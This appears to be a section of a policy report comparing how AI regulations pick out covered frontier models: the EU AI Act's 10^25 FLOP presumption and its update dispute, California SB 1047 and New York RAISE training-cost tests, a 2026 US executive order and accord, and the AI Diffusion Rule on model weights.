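The capability threshold comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before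 other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system.

The order lets the director either fix a level of cyber ability that applies whatever other models can do or raise the level as models improve, so the threshold is not necessarily frontier-indexed, despite the word "frontier" in the name. Because the testing process is classified, outsiders may be unable to tell which approach the government has taken. The order's definition does not use training compute, so a very large model with weak cyber skills could fall outside it.

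Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the voluntary framework for these reviews was ready by its August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about frontier-model regulation that week, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Semafor noted that companies without a briefing could find it hard to decide whether to take part. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still asking the president to release the framework, whereas any developer can look up a fixed compute figure, despite its faults.

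The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is not legally enforceable. It does not specify a single testing method or create a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

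The accord addresses companies that develop and deploy frontier models, but it appears to set no threshold for which companies qualify. Neither Hindustan Times nor Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions a compute figure or a capability test in describing the one-page text. In practice, the accord places only a moral obligation on those who sign it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, although both companies had made the July 2023 commitments.

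Selecting companies by signature gives the government a short, certain list without requiring it to estimate anyone's training compute. But a company that reaches the frontier later stays off the list until it chooses to join, and the most reluctant developers are the easiest to miss. The list had not grown by 3 December, when officials met the same six companies, with SpaceX representing xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

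The accord's text allows for its measures to become law later. A law meant to cover companies that have not signed would need another way to select them, such as a threshold. An executive order issued the same day as the accord could affect the wording of such a law. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that only Congress can put that definition into statute, and that the definition could be broader or narrower than the current one for artificial intelligence.

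## The EU AI Act: a relative definition with a fixed figure of 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act uses both a relative threshold and a fixed one to define the legal class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to the class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. To make this definition workable, the Act adds a presumption that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in the class. This figure has stayed the same since the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

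Companies that put such a model on the EU market have to evaluate it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

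### How a model enters the class

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". As in the UK's 2023 definition of frontier AI, a model that only matches the leader qualifies. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced or how close a match has to be. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's Capabilities Index, so if only the best model counted, Astra would not qualify. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the test is whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, which implies a group but does not give its size.

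Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, lists some of the criteria, such as the size of the training data, the number of users and the model's level of autonomy. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

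A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP therefore still enters the class as soon as its capabilities match those of the leading models, even if nobody has noticed. But on the Commission's reading, only training compute currently triggers the duty to notify the Commission. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute was 3 percent below the threshold. If that model turned out to match the leading models, its developer would have the other duties that come with the class but would not have to tell the Commission.

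| Way into the class | Who acts first | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | The company notifies the Commission | Arguments sent with the notification |
| Capabilities that match the leaders', with less compute | Nobody has to notify | No procedure in the guidelines |
| Commission decision | The Commission informs the company | Request for reassessment after six months |

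A company has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model crosses the threshold or once it knows that the model will. The Commission expects the company to estimate the model's total training compute before pre-training starts. The company reports the figure to two significant digits and explains how it arrived at that number. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company has to keep monitoring its compute for as long as the model is in use, because further training adds to the total.

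The Commission also treats everything a company builds on one of its own pre-training runs as the same model. Several releases with different names can therefore count as one model, so the legal count is closer to the number of training runs than to the number of products.

### The lower figure of 10^23 FLOP

Only a general-purpose model can be in the systemic-risk class, so the European Commission also had to say which models are general-purpose. The Act describes them as able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but it gives developers no simple way to check. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

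The figure of 10^23 FLOP comes from another recital, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single figure can replace separate limits on the two. The Commission found that 10^23 FLOP was typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data. It disregarded several smaller examples because academic groups and research nonprofits had trained them purely for research.

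The indicator can misclassify models in both directions, and when it does, the Act's definition prevails. A system that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP. An unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose.

Developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP normally have only basic duties. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, but they lose that exemption if the model is in the systemic-risk class. Crossing 10^25 FLOP therefore adds more duties for exempt developers than for developers of closed models.

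A run of 10^23 FLOP is already cheap and will keep getting cheaper. But frontier growth is no reason to raise this figure, because a model does not become less versatile when a better one appears. The figure is also easier to change than 10^25, because it appears only in guidelines, which do not bind companies or courts and which the Commission can revise without amending the Act.

### Contesting the presumption

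Under Article 52(2), a company that notifies the European Commission can argue that its model should "exceptionally" stay out of the class because it will not match the most advanced models. The Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet, and strongly advises companies to add details of the architecture, data and training methods. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The company has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

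In effect, the Act has a fixed threshold for entering the class and a relative one for leaving it, because the guidelines state that the required level of capability will change over time. As the frontier advances, a company whose model was trained with just over 10^25 FLOP should find it easier to contest the model's classification. A run of 2×10^25 FLOP uses 40 percent as much compute as Gemini Ultra, one of the largest runs known when the Act entered into force, but only 4 percent as much as Grok 4.

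However, the procedure is a poor substitute for updating the figure. The duties apply while the Commission considers the company's arguments, and the guidelines set no deadline for its decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the company must notify it again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. Safeguards do not help a company avoid the duties because, in the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still has risks to manage. The procedure is also meant for exceptions, so it will not work well if most models above 10^25 FLOP are far behind the frontier.

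The timing also disadvantages companies. They have to notify the Commission before training, and it compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If a company notifies in January and then trains for nine months, its forecast is compared with January's leading models, even though the finished model might be well behind the frontier by October.

There is also no obvious way to declassify a model that was at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. A company whose model the Commission has designated can request reassessment every six months if it has new reasons, but the guidelines describe no such procedure for models classified through the presumption. A frontier-indexed definition should stop covering older models, but under this procedure they may stay classified.

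### Does the figure have to rise?

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act lets the Commission change details of an EU law without proposing a new one. The guidelines call this a power, but "shall" makes it a duty. The duty is loose because Article 51 sets no date or test for when an update becomes necessary.

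The phrase "reflect the state of the art" suggests raising the figure as the frontier advances, but Article 51(3) also mentions "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure if the aim is to keep covering models with the same capability. Recital 111 shows that these two developments bear on the compute figure, not just on whether the Commission should add benchmarks. It calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and gives both developments as reasons to adjust it, without saying in which direction.

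The choice makes a very large difference. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 and applies the illustrative growth rates from the first section for 28 months.

| What the update keeps constant | Figure in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capability | 7.7×10^23 FLOP |
| Training budget | 2.2×10^25 FLOP |
| Distance from the largest run, if compute grew 4.5-fold a year | 3.3×10^26 FLOP |

The highest of these figures is more than 400 times the lowest and depends on a trend that known training runs have not followed. Gemini Ultra's training compute was five times the legal threshold. For Grok 4 to exceed the threshold by the same factor, the Commission would have to set it at 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were 3.3×10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Grok 4 would be the only models with known compute estimates above it.

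Article 3(64) is the best guide to which quantity the Commission should keep constant. The presumption is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, and under recital 111 thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and risk. A figure that keeps capability constant would instead identify models as good as those of 2024.

Algorithmic progress also has less effect on a relative definition than it seems to. When every developer has access to a better method, the leader's next model improves too, and a rival still needs about as much compute as the leader to match it. The method saves compute only for a rival that wants to match an older model. If the leader trained its model t years ago with F operations, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rival needs about

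F / 3^t

Training a model to match Grok 4 in December 2026, seventeen months after Grok 4's release, would take about 10^26 FLOP. That is a fifth of what xAI used but ten times the Act's figure of 10^25 FLOP.

The definition therefore supports a higher figure as long as the most capable models use more compute than their predecessors, but it would support a lower one if developers started reaching the frontier with smaller training runs. As noted earlier, Heim and Koessler also leave the direction of change open. Read on its own, the text requires the Commission to keep the figure useful for identifying frontier models, but not to raise it.

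### The dispute over updating

The people who wrote the detailed safety rules were among the first to press for an update to the threshold. Those rules are part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. In a statement accompanying the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They accepted that 10^25 FLOP may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but pointed to estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years, as in the forecasts described earlier.

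They proposed that the Commission update the figure, set up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, or look into thresholds based on measures other than compute, including capability. They said it could also publish enforcement priorities stating that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

The chairs compared a number of companies with a number of models, but only twelve developers had made the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and some of them may not have offered their models in Europe. When the chairs wrote, the fixed figure therefore still covered about as many companies as they had planned for. They were warning about the years ahead, when cheaper hardware lets developers who cannot afford frontier runs reach the threshold.

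The Commission's guidelines followed eight days later and set out the procedure for contesting a classification. This met the chairs' request for a mechanism but fell short of the fast one they wanted, because the procedure set no deadline and did not pause the duties during a challenge.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. He also reported that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to address the threshold through a delegated act, separately from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

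In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In it, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined how to measure and verify training compute and how to keep a threshold effective. They proposed reviewing the threshold regularly and having regulators and expert groups assess it between reviews. They also discussed ways to find undeclared training runs, including protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

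Under such a procedure, the figure would stay fixed between reviews, and the interval would determine how far it could fall behind the largest training run. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, the Commission would have to review the figure about every eighteen months to keep the gap from growing more than tenfold between reviews. Assessment between reviews would help if growth were faster than expected, and would avoid pointless changes if growth stopped.

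Early in 2026, an update to the compute threshold looked likely. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Work on the criteria for systemic risk was listed as a lower priority, so the Commission seemed readier to reconsider the number than the other ways of identifying models with systemic risk. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had asked it to. Tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the following months.

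### The position in December 2026

The figure is still 10^25 FLOP, and there is no public sign of a delegated act to change it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and changed some definitions in Article 3, but it did not change the definition of high-impact capabilities or Articles 51 to 55. The amended Act, as it stood in September, has the same presumption and the same instruction to update it. The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, which could help the office handle a growing number of models. The chairs had asked for something more definite, a safety unit of 100 people.

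It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. In its first enforcement step, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers in late August 2026. This did not reveal which companies are covered. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

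A Commission spokesperson confirmed that more than 30 companies received a request for information, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). That figure probably includes companies without systemic-risk models. The requests covered safety and copyright, and both Euractiv and Mondaq connect the figure to copyright and training data. The duties in those areas are basic ones that apply to general-purpose models far below 10^25 FLOP.

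The Commission has not said how many companies received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received none, because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, said that companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties. The total could therefore be above or below the 5 to 15 that the chairs had in mind.

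In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers. Virkkunen defended the Act's ability to keep up with new developments and pointed to the advice of a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### Waiting or acting

Supporters of waiting can appeal to legal certainty, because with a stable figure, companies planning large training runs know which duties to prepare for. This is a good reason not to lower the figure suddenly, since that would impose new duties on companies that had planned to stay below it. It is a weaker reason not to raise the figure, since a company that prepared for duties it no longer has would have wasted some money without breaking any law.

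The regime is also largely untested. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it may want to learn from the first answers before it decides which companies to release. However, companies have to report their compute figures to the Commission, so it should know better than any outside forecaster how many models are above the threshold and by how much.

A more serious reason for caution is that training compute has become a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models in July 2025. Of these, Epoch AI's list from that time puts only Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 FLOP, and that estimate is speculative. If the Commission had raised the figure to 10^26 that summer, it might have removed the presumption from the other two. They would have stayed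 in the class because of their capabilities, but their developers would no longer have had to notify anyone. Outsiders cannot check whether the same would happen in 2026, because most leading models have no compute estimates.

Waiting also causes problems, mainly for companies behind the frontier. On the price assumptions used earlier, the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $3.6 million in 2026. A company that spends this much may still be far from having a frontier model, but it must either meet the full duties or prove that it should be exempt, and the AI Office has to spend time on each case. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, wanted regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission can do that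 without changing the figure, but the other companies would still have the same legal duties and could not be sure that the Commission wouldn't enforce them.

A smaller increase, to perhaps 3×10^25 FLOP, would exempt some of the companies furthest behind, with less risk of exempting a frontier model. But at the growth rates used above, the largest training run would grow by the same factor in less than nine months. The threshold would then be as far below the largest run as it is now, so a single increase makes sense only as part of a schedule of reviews like the one Erben and colleagues proposed.

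Part of the difficulty is that the same threshold triggers both notification, which takes little effort and gives early warning of large training runs, and the much more demanding duties to evaluate and secure a model. If the Act had separate thresholds, the Commission could keep notification at 10^25 FLOP and reserve the demanding duties for models nearer the frontier. Since it has only one, raising it to spare a company those duties also ends the early warning. The Code reduces the burden somewhat with lighter duties for models similar to existing ones, but separating the thresholds would probably take another amendment by the Parliament and the member states.

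## Training-cost tests in California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE bill

The EU's compute threshold changes only when the European Commission changes it. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE bill instead applied to models that exceeded both a compute threshold and $100 million in training costs. As chips improve, $100 million pays for more compute, so the amount of compute needed to meet the cost test can rise without an amendment.

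Neither test is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. New York's RAISE bill (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) passed the state senate on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The final version of RAISE, like California's later SB 53, uses annual revenue above $500 million instead of training cost to identify large developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

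### The two bills

SB 1047 would have required developers of a covered model to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down fully before training began. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated this cost from the average market price of renting cloud computing power when training started.

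Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tunes someone else's covered model becomes the developer of a new one if it uses at least 3×10^25 operations and spends more than $10 million. The bill calls copies with smaller changes derivatives, and the original developer's safety protocol has to take them into account. Taken literally, the definition includes a copy fine-tuned with fewer operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $1,000. The drafters can hardly have meant this, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reads the bill as treating any fine-tuned copy that doesn't qualify as a new covered model as a derivative.

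SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts every year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index. The state's Government Operations Agency, which had no power over the dollar amounts, would have had to issue new compute figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a database copy of the bill, the agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models likely to cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, as well as federal thresholds and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the new compute figures.

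The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) has the same two conditions for a new model, but most of its duties begin before deployment rather than before training. It counts only the cost of the final training run, calculated at the average published price of cloud compute in the United States. It has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, but it covers models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model costs more than $5 million.

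| | SB 1047 | RAISE bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| New model | more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | the same |
| Model made from another | fine-tuning with at least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million | distillation for more than $5 million |
| Prices | average market price of cloud compute | average published US price of cloud compute |
| Inflation adjustment | every year | none |
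| Who can change the compute figure | a state agency, every year | only the legislature |

An earlier version of the bill that the New York State Senate published covered distilled models at any cost. A comment on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a hypothetical case in which the $5 million minimum could matter. A hedge fund has spent $100 million on specialized models, and an intern there spends a few hundred dollars distilling a large model from Meta. Without a minimum, the intern's project might bring the whole fund under the law.

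The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 has a second safeguard against this. Its duties apply only to a "large developer", which has trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The fund's specialized models would count toward that total only if they were frontier models themselves. Any company that trains a frontier model from scratch exceeds $100 million with that one model, so the total matters only for companies that distill. A company whose distilled models cost $6 million each would have to make 17 of them before the bill applied to it.

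### How a dollar figure follows hardware

Let B be the dollar figure and p the price of one operation. The threshold in FLOP is then

B / p

When the price of compute, p, falls, the threshold measured in FLOP rises. Suppose $100 million buys 10^26 FLOP in year 0, and the largest training run that year also uses 10^26 FLOP. If the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, $100 million buys about 5.4×10^26 FLOP in year 5. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, by then it is about 1,800 times its year-0 size.

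Current estimates are somewhat higher. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips grew 1.49-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, and frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year.

| After five years | Illustrative rates | Current estimates |
|---|---|---|
| What $100 million buys | 5.4×10^26 FLOP | 7.3×10^26 FLOP |
| Largest training run | 1.8×10^29 FLOP | 3.1×10^29 FLOP |
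| Largest run divided by the dollar threshold | about 340 | about 430 |
| Largest run divided by a fixed 10^26 | about 1,800 | about 3,100 |

The dollar threshold therefore tracks hardware prices, and it lags far behind the frontier. On current estimates, the band of covered models would widen by 2.6 orders of magnitude in five years, compared with 3.5 under a fixed compute threshold. Uncertainty about hardware progress makes little difference. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for annual growth in performance per dollar is 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold, so $100 million would buy between 4.7×10^26 and 1.3×10^27 FLOP in year 5.

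A fixed dollar threshold also falls behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year, because developers increase compute much faster than chips get cheaper. At that rate, if a frontier run costs $100 million in year 0, one in year 5 would cost about $53 billion. The threshold would have to grow at the same rate to stay near the frontier.

Whether the lag is a defect depends on the test's purpose. SB 1047's supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the vast majority of AI startups would have few or no new duties. A dollar threshold suits that aim because a company that cannot spend $100 million on one model stays out of scope however cheap compute becomes. The same threshold works poorly for limiting the law to the few leading models, because the number of companies that can afford $100 million may keep growing.

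SB 1047's inflation adjustment would have changed little. Epoch AI's figure of 1.49-fold annual growth in performance per dollar is in constant dollars. Without correcting for inflation, the growth was 1.45-fold. At these rates, the compute that the threshold amount buys would rise over five years to 7.3×10^26 FLOP if the amount is adjusted for inflation, and to 6.4×10^26 if it is not, as in New York's bill. The adjustment keeps the real value of $100 million from shrinking, but consumer prices have almost nothing to do with the cost of frontier training.

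Measured in compute, the threshold would also rise unevenly. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer planning a training run two years ahead could not have been sure how much compute $100 million would buy.

### When a model has to pass both tests

A model is covered only if it exceeds both figures, so the higher one decides. If C is the compute figure, the effective threshold is

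L = max(C, B / p)

With thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, the two tests coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. When compute costs more than that, the compute test determines which models are covered and the dollar test has no effect, so rising prices cannot lower the threshold below 10^26 operations. When compute is cheaper, the dollar test determines coverage and exempts some models above 10^26.

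SB 1047 covers fine-tuned models through both a compute threshold of 3×10^25 operations and a cost threshold of $10 million. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, that much compute costs $30 million, so the cost threshold excludes no model that meets the compute threshold. It would start to matter once the price fell by two-thirds, which would take about three years at the rates above. RAISE's test for distilled models has only a dollar figure, so nothing keeps that threshold from falling.

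Because a model had to meet both tests, California's agency could have raised the effective threshold as far as it liked but lowered it only to the amount of compute that $100 million buys. If it had raised the compute figure to 10^27, that figure alone would have determined which models were covered until $100 million could buy that much compute. If it had lowered the figure to 10^25 because of better algorithms, most of the models newly above it would still have been out of scope because they cost less than $100 million.

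Some descriptions of SB 1047 leave out the compute figure. Bommasani and colleagues describe the bill as setting a threshold of $100 million, and the blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, also describes its scope for developers in dollars. This shorthand is accurate only while 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, that much compute cost about $70 million, so the dollar test set the effective threshold at about 1.4×10^26 FLOP.

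### Cloud prices can rise

The calculations so far assume that cloud prices follow the price of chips, but the two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI bases its estimates on purchase prices, whereas both bills use rental prices. Rental prices depend on how scarce chips are as well as what they cost to make.

A one-year contract for an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), so $100 million bought 28 percent less compute. Rents for the B200, a newer Blackwell chip, rose even faster, by 120 percent since January, according to data cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. For a developer renting B200s, the amount of compute needed to reach the dollar threshold would have fallen by more than half within the year.

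"Average market price" is also ambiguous. The table shows how much the choice of price matters. The figures are for an H100 using 16-bit numbers, a common format, and running at 40 percent of its peak speed, the middle of the range that Epoch AI assumes for training.

| Price of one H100 | Per hour | What $100 million buys | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 8.4×10^25 FLOP | $119 million |
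| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 6.1×10^25 FLOP | $165 million |
| Actual transactions, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | 5.2×10^25 FLOP | $192 million |
| Advertised rates, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | 4.0×10^25 FLOP | $248 million |
| Nebius, a cloud company, from October 2026 | $4.50 | 3.2×10^25 FLOP | $316 million |

The two mid-October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the last price comes from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At every price in the table, 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million, so the compute threshold alone would determine whether a model is covered.

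Assuming 8-bit operations can reverse this, because an H100 is then twice as fast and the costs halve. In mid-October 2026, a run of 10^26 FLOP would then have cost $96 million at transaction prices and $124 million at advertised ones. A run slightly above 10^26 FLOP would be in scope at the advertised price and out of scope at the transaction price. RAISE requires published prices, but SB 1047 does not, so a developer could reasonably have chosen the lower figure under SB 1047.

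SemiAnalysis says, however, that companies negotiate most rentals privately, for six months or longer, and that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a market with quotes scattered across many venues. The bills also don't specify which chips to include in the average or how long a rental to assume.

Both bills calculate training cost using prices at the start of training, so a developer can work out the cost in advance, and a later fall in prices does not remove a model from coverage. But SB 1047 does not specify whether a model that cost $101 million stays covered after the inflation adjustment raises the threshold to $103 million.

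### Which costs count

Many frontier developers own chips or hold long-term contracts, so their compute costs can differ greatly from current rental prices. Google pays close to production cost for its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, which other companies buy at a price that includes Nvidia's profit. If the bills had counted actual spending, Google could have trained a much larger model than its rivals before reaching $100 million. Pricing every developer's compute at cloud rates removes most of this advantage.

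The final training run is only part of what a model costs. RAISE's definition of cost excludes failed runs, small-scale experiments and research. SB 1047 counts the computing power "used to train" the model. That could include more than the final run, although *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that estimates of training compute usually leave out test runs. Counting only the final run makes the test easier to apply, but it rewards developers who do more of their work beforehand. A company could spend $300 million on experiments that make its final run more efficient, complete that run for $90 million and stay out of scope.

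The best-known example of this accounting is DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, which put the model's training cost at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that the total left out earlier research and experiments. This is close to RAISE's method, which also prices the final run at market rents and ignores what the company paid for its chips.

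Adding the missing costs would probably not have brought V3 into scope. Even if research and failed runs had cost fifteen times as much as the final run, the total would have been about $90 million, and the model's training compute was only a few percent of 10^26. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that small companies can build highly influential and potentially risky models. A cost test would miss such models even with more complete accounting, because they are cheap to train.

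The choice of price could matter more for RAISE's $5 million test. If a developer distilled a frontier model using as many chip-hours as V3 did, the cost would be $4.7 million at the lowest H100 price in the table and $9.8 million at the advertised rate. The distilled model would therefore be exempt if the lowest price were used, but covered at the advertised rate.

### Who checks the figure

Both bills leave the calculation to the developer, who only has to assess the cost "reasonably". Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies tend to conclude that they are out of scope when the decision is theirs. The yearly audits that SB 1047 required would not have caught a developer that wrongly excluded itself, because only developers of covered models had to hire an auditor.

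SB 1047 provided some outside checks. If a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, operators of large computing clusters had to assess whether the customer intended to do so. They also had to keep records for seven years. These operators would know the number of chips and hours used, which are the main inputs to the cost calculation, but a developer with its own data center has no outside operator. The bill also protected employees who reported violations to the state. RAISE has no comparable provisions and relies on the attorney general to sue.

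SB 1047 also used the training-cost calculation to cap fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The cap was 10 percent of the training compute's value at cloud prices for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a $100 million model, these caps are $10 million and $30 million, the same as RAISE's fixed maximums. For a $1 billion model, they are ten times as high. SB 1047's fines would therefore have kept up with frontier spending much better than its threshold, but they also gave developers another reason to report a low cost.

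Defenders of a cost test can reply that companies already keep the necessary records, since no company spends $100 million on a training run without tracking the money. This is a good answer to complaints about paperwork, but it does not solve the problem of comparing developers, because the records show what each company paid, while both bills measure cost at market prices. Bommasani and colleagues also consider monetary cost hard to calibrate across developers.

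Using market prices makes developers easier to compare, but it also makes the dollar test more like a compute test. If everyone applies the same prices, cost depends on how many chips of each type a developer used and for how long. A state agency could remove most of the remaining ambiguity by publishing one official price per operation each year. The dollar figure would then amount to a compute threshold that the agency recalculates annually, and companies would no longer have to choose the price that decides whether the law applies to them.

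## The US AI Diffusion Rule: a floor tied to the best open-weight model

The California and New York bills tied part of their thresholds to the price of computing. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department instead tied a threshold to the best open-weight model, the most advanced model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of advanced chips and of the unpublished weights of the most powerful closed models. According to the law firm Steptoe, it would have created the first export controls on model weights.

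### Which weights needed a license

The rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110. Sending the weights of such a model abroad required a license, which the bureau would normally refuse unless the destination was one of 18 partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could receive weights without a license, even at sites in most other countries, if they followed specified security measures. People abroad could still use these models over the internet, because the rule restricted only the weights.

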